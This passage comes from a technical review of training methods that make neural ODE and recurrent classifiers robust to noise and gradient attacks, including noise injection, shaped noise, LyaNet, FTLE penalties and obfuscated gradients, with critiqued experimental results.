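where x is the current piece of input, a is an activation function such as tanh, and A, W, U and b are learned. Part of the noise has constant strength, and part is proportional to each neuron's rate of change. They switch all of it off after training.

Their first theorem extends Bishop's calculation to this setting. Noise that enters at one step passes through every later step, so its contribution to the loss depends on the product of the later Jacobians and on the curvature of the loss. Training with noise therefore discourages disturbances from growing between any step and the last. Another curvature term can be negative, but it is negligible when the time steps are short.

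A second theorem gives a minimum distance between a training input and the decision boundary. This minimum rises with the true class's lead in probability and falls with the greatest growth in any direction. The theorem uses the largest growth over a whole region of inputs, whereas noise training lowers growth along the paths of the training examples. Noise training therefore tends to raise the guaranteed distance but isn't certain to. Lim and colleagues also warn that too much contraction makes gradients vanish and limits what the network can learn.

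Their third theorem concerns noise that stays on. Consider two runs that receive the same noise but start from slightly different states, and suppose the noise changes the gap between them with a strength between r₁ and r₂ times the gap. According to the theorem, the gap shrinks in the long run if

μ + K‖W‖ − r₁² + r₂²/2 < 0,

where μ is the largest eigenvalue of (A + Aᵀ)/2, K is the steepest slope of a, and ‖W‖ is the largest singular value of W. If the first two terms add up to 0.1 and r₁ = r₂ = 0.6, the total is −0.08. Noise can therefore stabilize a network that would otherwise be unstable.

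Only noise that depends on the state can have this stabilizing effect, because constant noise pushes both runs equally and so doesn't change the gap between them. The direction of the noise also matters, although the condition covers only its strength. By Pythagoras' theorem, a push at right angles to the gap always lengthens it. Lim and colleagues switch the noise off for testing, so this kind of stabilization can help during training but can't protect the finished classifier.

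For their main test, they trained networks with 128 hidden neurons to read handwritten digits one pixel at a time, in 784 steps. The table gives average accuracy over ten training runs. The last column shows accuracy on images in which 10% of the pixels turn black or white.

| Network | Clean | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | 10% of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antisymmetric | 97.5% | 45.7% | 22.3% | 17.0% | 42.6% |
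| Exponential | 96.7% | 86.7% | 58.1% | 33.3% | 43.4% |
| Lipschitz, no training noise | 99.2% | 98.4% | 78.9% | 47.1% | 73.5% |
| Lipschitz, weaker training noise | 99.1% | 98.9% | 88.4% | 62.9% | 78.7% |
| Lipschitz, stronger training noise | 99.1% | 98.9% | 92.2% | 73.5% | 85.5% |

Training with stronger internal noise raised accuracy at σ = 0.3 by 26.4 points and lowered it on clean digits by 0.1 points. The accuracy figures imply that noise at σ = 0.3 changed between 52.1% and 53.7% of decisions in the network trained without internal noise, and between 25.6% and 27.4% in the network trained with more of it. Neither network was trained on noisy images, so the benefit of training with noise in the state carried over to noise in the pixels. This is probably because each noisy pixel pushes the state in one direction, and independent noise in all 128 neurons includes some noise in that direction.

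The first two rows show that a network designed for stability can still be sensitive to noise. The antisymmetric network has weights that keep disturbances from growing or shrinking much, and the exponential network uses orthogonal recurrent weights, which preserve lengths. Both lost far more accuracy than the Lipschitz network. If a network preserved every disturbance exactly, independent noise from 784 pixels could accumulate to 28 times the noise from one pixel, so a network has to damp noise as well as avoid amplifying it.

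The gains were smaller on heartbeat recordings, which the networks had to label normal or abnormal. At σ = 1.2, training with noise raised accuracy from 88.9% to 92.6%. Accuracy on clean recordings was 97.7% with or without noise in training.

Accuracy on attacked digits also rose, from 37.1% to 70.6% at the largest perturbation size. But this attack takes only one step along the sign of the gradient, so a stronger attack would probably find more errors.

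### Giving the noise the right shape

Bishop's calculation assumes noise of equal strength in every direction. If the noise has covariance matrix C, the penalty becomes tr(JCJᵀ), which weights growth in each direction by the strength of the noise there. A designer who knows which disturbances to expect can concentrate the noise in the directions they affect. Suppose a kind of blur changes the activity of a layer of 1,000 neurons along only 10 perpendicular directions. Equal noise in all neurons puts 1% of its total variance into those directions. Confining the noise to those directions, with the same total variance, makes the average penalty on growth there 100 times as large.

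*Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* tested this in June 2026 on a small convolutional network for Fashion-MNIST. The researchers ran clean and altered images through the trained network and measured the differences in its second layer. They then added Gaussian noise with the same covariance as those differences to that layer, froze the weights through that layer, and retrained the later layers on clean images for ten epochs. For comparison, they tried noise that matched each neuron's variance but ignored correlations, and noise of equal strength in every neuron. Within each test, all three kinds had the same total variance. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs.

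| Test images | Shaped noise | Matched variances only | Equal noise | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 82% | 70% | 62% | 59% |
| Impulse noise | 82% | 72% | 69% | 57% |
| Motion blur | 64% | 29% | 29% | 30% |
| Changed brightness | 84% | 61% | 44% | 57% |
| Elastic distortion | 77% | 79% | 79% | 79% |
| Gradient attack, limit 0.16 | 35% | 13% | 9% | 0% |

The correlations account for the entire gain against motion blur, which probably disturbs many neurons together. Equal noise made the network worse on images with changed brightness. No kind of noise helped with elastic distortion.

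The researchers matched the shape of the noise to the type and strength of the alteration in each test, so these figures do not measure robustness to unfamiliar disturbances. For alterations other than attacks, most of the benefit depended on that match. The match mattered much less for attacks, where noise shaped for any one of three gradient attacks gave nearly the same protection as noise shaped for the other two.

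More noise also cost more clean accuracy, and the best amount depended on the test. Against medium motion blur, accuracy fell from 70% to 64% when they quadrupled the variance. Against a strong iterative attack with a limit of 0.10, the same increase raised accuracy from 45% to 55%. (The paper also gives 55% for a limit of 0.166, but its table has 33% at 0.16, so the higher figure probably belongs to the smaller attack.)

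The researchers repeated part of the experiment with a vision transformer that classified over 98% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Shaped noise again produced the largest gain in accuracy under attack, provided they chose its strength to suit the attack, and too much noise again lowered accuracy on clean images. They ran only four repetitions and didn't test this network on blur or random noise.

*Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (Klein, 2025), a thesis partly about analog chips, compared several ways to protect networks from noisy computation. Training with noise worked best, but here too only when the training noise had the same characteristics as the noise in use. A chip's noise drifts with temperature, so a designer can't measure it once and rely on the result. Klein reports that a version of the method with adaptive noise scaling kept performance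 stable under such changes.

### Steering the state towards the right class

A designer can train the dynamics to approach the correct answer from any state, instead of discouraging growth in general. Control engineers prove such behavior with a Lyapunov function V, a quantity that is zero at the goal, positive elsewhere and always falling along the system's path. If V falls at a rate of at least κV, it is at most V(0)e^(−κt) at time t.

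Jimenez Rodriguez, Ames and Yue (2022), in *LyaNet*, applied this idea to neural ODEs. For each training image, V is the cross-entropy loss the network would have if it answered from its current state η. Their training loss penalizes violations of the required fall:

max{0, ∇V·f + κV}.

f is the state's rate of change and ∇V is the gradient of V with respect to the state, so ∇V·f is the rate at which V changes. If the ten classes start with equal probabilities, V starts at ln 10, or 2.30. With κ = 2 and no violations, V falls to at most 0.31 by time 1, so the true class has a probability of at least 73%.

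In LyaNet, the image stays in the equation throughout the run and can keep changing the state, whereas in the attractor classifiers the image sets only the starting state.

The method also comes with a guarantee. An image keeps its correct label under any change of at most ε per pixel if

δ ≤ ln 2 − (Kε/κ)(1 − e^(−κ)),

where δ limits the final loss on the clean image and K is a Lipschitz constant of the dynamics. With κ = 2 and δ = 0.31, a guarantee for changes of 8 grey levels out of 255 requires K to be no more than about 28. The dynamics must also satisfy the Lyapunov condition for that image, and low violations on training images don't prove this for a new one. Gaussian noise is a further difficulty. With σ = 0.1, it practically always changes at least one coordinate of a CIFAR-10 image by more than 0.3, ten times the limit in this example.

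In the 2022 experiments, the method gave mixed results under gradient attacks. On CIFAR-10, it raised a neural ODE's accuracy from 81.5% to 82.8% on clean images and from 24.3% to 41.0% under attacks of up to 8 grey levels per pixel. Under attacks with a Euclidean length of about 0.5, accuracy barely changed, from 61.1% to 61.8%. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy under the 8-grey-level attacks rose from 22.1% to 53.7%.

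The benefit almost disappeared on CIFAR-100, where accuracy under the first attack was 7.2% with ordinary training and 8.9% with the new loss. That small gain is uncertain because the published clean and attacked error rates for LyaNet on CIFAR-100 match those of an ordinary residual network to the second decimal, which may be a copying error.

A second version, for networks with much larger states, checked the condition only at a few points along each path. It lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the first attack from 11.2% to 9.0%. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the coarse steps broke the condition that the guarantee depends on. They didn't test either version with random noise.

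Even without an attack, the loss on 512 correctly classified CIFAR-100 images fell much faster during the run than in ordinary neural ODEs. An operator could therefore stop the calculation early and still usually get the right answer.

### Penalizing growth early or throughout

A more direct method is to add the finite-time Lyapunov exponent (FTLE) to the training loss. Kuehn and Wöhrer tried this in *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* on the two-moons task, with 4,000 training points in the plane. Their networks ran for 10 time units, and the penalty was a constant times the average of

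max{λ(T₁), 0.05},

where λ(T₁) is the largest exponent over the first T₁ time units. The threshold of 0.05 means that training doesn't push exponents below that value.

When the penalty covered the whole run, the exponents fell by similar amounts almost everywhere, but the decision regions hardly changed. The penalty does not apply to the final layer, so that layer's weights can grow to compensate. For example, if the largest exponent falls from 0.4 to 0.2, total growth falls from about 55-fold to 7.4-fold, and final-layer weights 7.4 times as large can restore the original scores. Judged by its exponents alone, the network would seem much more stable, but its decisions would flip as often as before.

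Penalizing only the early phase instead widened the zone where the two classes have nearly equal probabilities, and the FTLE ridge faded in the centre of the map. Predictions on the data remained accurate. Kuehn and Wöhrer found this both in a network with one fixed law of motion and in a network that switched between five laws. They applied the penalty to the first 2 time units in the fixed network, when most of the straightening of the curved boundary happens, and to the first 6 in the switching network.

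They conclude that the early penalty improves adversarial robustness, but they show only maps of a few networks and do not count successful attacks or decisions changed by noise. A wider zone of low confidence does not necessarily make decisions harder to change. If an input's probability drops from 0.9 to 0.55, its decision stays the same, and its distance to the boundary may too. The wider zone is useful mainly to an operator who can reject uncertain answers, because an input pushed just across the boundary is more likely to be flagged as uncertain.

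The aim is almost the opposite of that of Panahi and colleagues, whose fine-tuning concentrated growth into a ridge along the boundary. Both groups describe their change as improving robustness. Measuring flip rates for both kinds of network on the same two-moons data would be an easy way to compare them.

An early penalty also takes less computation. Training must differentiate the network once to find its sensitivity and again to find how the weights affect that sensitivity. Kuehn and Wöhrer calculate that this computation grows with the square of T₁, so penalizing the first 2 of 10 time units takes about 4% as much as penalizing the whole run. They leave images, where this saving would matter most, to future work.

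### When an attack fails for the wrong reason

Most of the evidence for stability training comes from attacks that follow gradients. If something disrupts the gradients, such an attack can fail even though small changes to the input would cause errors. Researchers call this problem obfuscated gradients or gradient masking.

In *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020) studied a network of their own design. Its state has two parts, with weights W from the first to the second and −Wᵀ from the second to the first. Without activation functions, this arrangement only rotates the state, so disturbances keep their length. With activation functions and a little damping, Huang and colleagues prove that sufficiently small input changes stay small however long the system runs. The theorem gives no estimate of how small the changes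 must be, and Huang and colleagues set the damping to zero in most of their experiments.

On CIFAR-10, the stabilized network was more accurate than an adversarially trained residual network under a short attack, but less accurate under a long one. Without any adversarial training, it classified 89.4% of clean images correctly, compared with 76.3% for the adversarially trained network. When the attack took 20 steps and could change each pixel by about 8 grey levels, the stabilized network was right on 61.6% of attacked images and the adversarially trained one on 45.2%. With 1,000 steps, the stabilized network's accuracy fell to 24.3%, while the other's was still 44.7%. The large drop shows that the 20-step attack had missed many of the stabilized network's errors.

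Huang and colleagues traced the problem to the solver, the program that computes the network's motion in small time steps. They used larger residual networks in which only the first layer was a stabilized neural ODE, and trained one for each solver setting.

| Solver | Clean | 20 attack steps | 1,000 attack steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler, fixed steps | 94.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Runge–Kutta, fixed steps | 92.1% | 0% | 0% |
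| Dormand–Prince, adaptive steps, tolerance 0.001 | 94.3% | 63.9% | 46.2% |
| Dormand–Prince, adaptive steps, tolerance 0.1 | 94.2% | 71.2% | 63.2% |

An adaptive solver estimates its error and adjusts the length of each step to keep that error within a tolerance. A slight change to the image can alter the step lengths, and therefore the output and the gradient. The attack then follows a gradient that partly reflects the solver's error. The less precise setting, with a tolerance of 0.1, appeared more robust, which is consistent with this explanation. Neural ODEs without the stabilizing weights showed the same pattern.

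Numerical instability could instead explain the failures with fixed steps. If the state rotates by one radian per time unit, the exact motion preserves the length of a disturbance, but Euler's method with steps of length 1 increases it by 41%. However, the Runge–Kutta method changes the length by less than 1% in the same case, and the network that used it also scored 0%.

The comparison isn't conclusive on its own, because each solver setting used a separately trained network. Huang and colleagues therefore also used an attack with more reliable gradients and another that tries random changes and compares the scores, without needing gradients. They report that adaptive solvers did not protect the networks against either. Another useful check would be to compute an attack using a fixed-step copy of a network and then apply it to the adaptive original.

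The same question applies to the results for LyaNet, which also came from gradient attacks on neural ODEs. Those results don't show that the gains are false, but the gains would be more credible if they held up under a gradient-free attack. Random noise tests avoid this problem because they don't use gradients, but they can easily miss a small region of errors.

### What each method gains and costs

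The table compares results with and without each method. The recurrent network results are for the stronger internal noise, and the shaped noise results are for the gradient attack from the earlier table.

| Method and data | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under random noise | Accuracy under attack | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal noise in a recurrent network, digits | 99.2% → 99.1% | 47.1% → 73.5% | 37.1% → 70.6% | Random draws at every time step in training |
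| Shaped noise, clothing | Falls as noise increases | 59% → 82% | 0% → 35% | Measuring the covariance and retraining the later layers |
| LyaNet, CIFAR-10 | 81.5% → 82.8% | Not measured | 24.3% → 41.0% | Checking many states for each image |
| Early FTLE penalty, two moons | Little change | Not measured | Not measured | A second differentiation in training |

The datasets, noise levels and attacks differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the methods. The noise results also measure different things, because the recurrent network had never trained on noisy images, while the covariance of the shaped noise was chosen using noisy images.

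LyaNet's extra computation may not slow training overall. Its first version samples states at random and checks them in parallel, without running the ODE solver during training. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues found that 500 samples were enough even for a state with 100 coordinates, and that training often took less time than usual. This approach becomes impractical for states with hundreds of thousands of coordinates, because random samples rarely fall near the path the network's state follows.

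Adversarial training takes more computation. If the search takes ten steps, each training step needs about ten extra forward and backward passes through the network. Adversarial training also gave better protection in the one direct comparison with shaped noise. Under a gradient attack with a limit of 0.1, the adversarially trained network classified 74% of the clothing images correctly, compared with 57% for the network with shaped noise.

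Plain Gaussian noise on the input takes the least computation of the alternatives, with only one random draw per image, and any more elaborate method should have to beat it. In the clothing experiments, input noise with σ = 0.45 protected about as well as shaped noise against weak and moderate attacks, but less well against strong ones. Combining shaped noise with input noise at σ = 0.25 worked better than either alone, particularly against strong attacks. The researchers didn't test input noise against blur or brightness changes, where they expected it to help little because equal noise inside the network had not helped.
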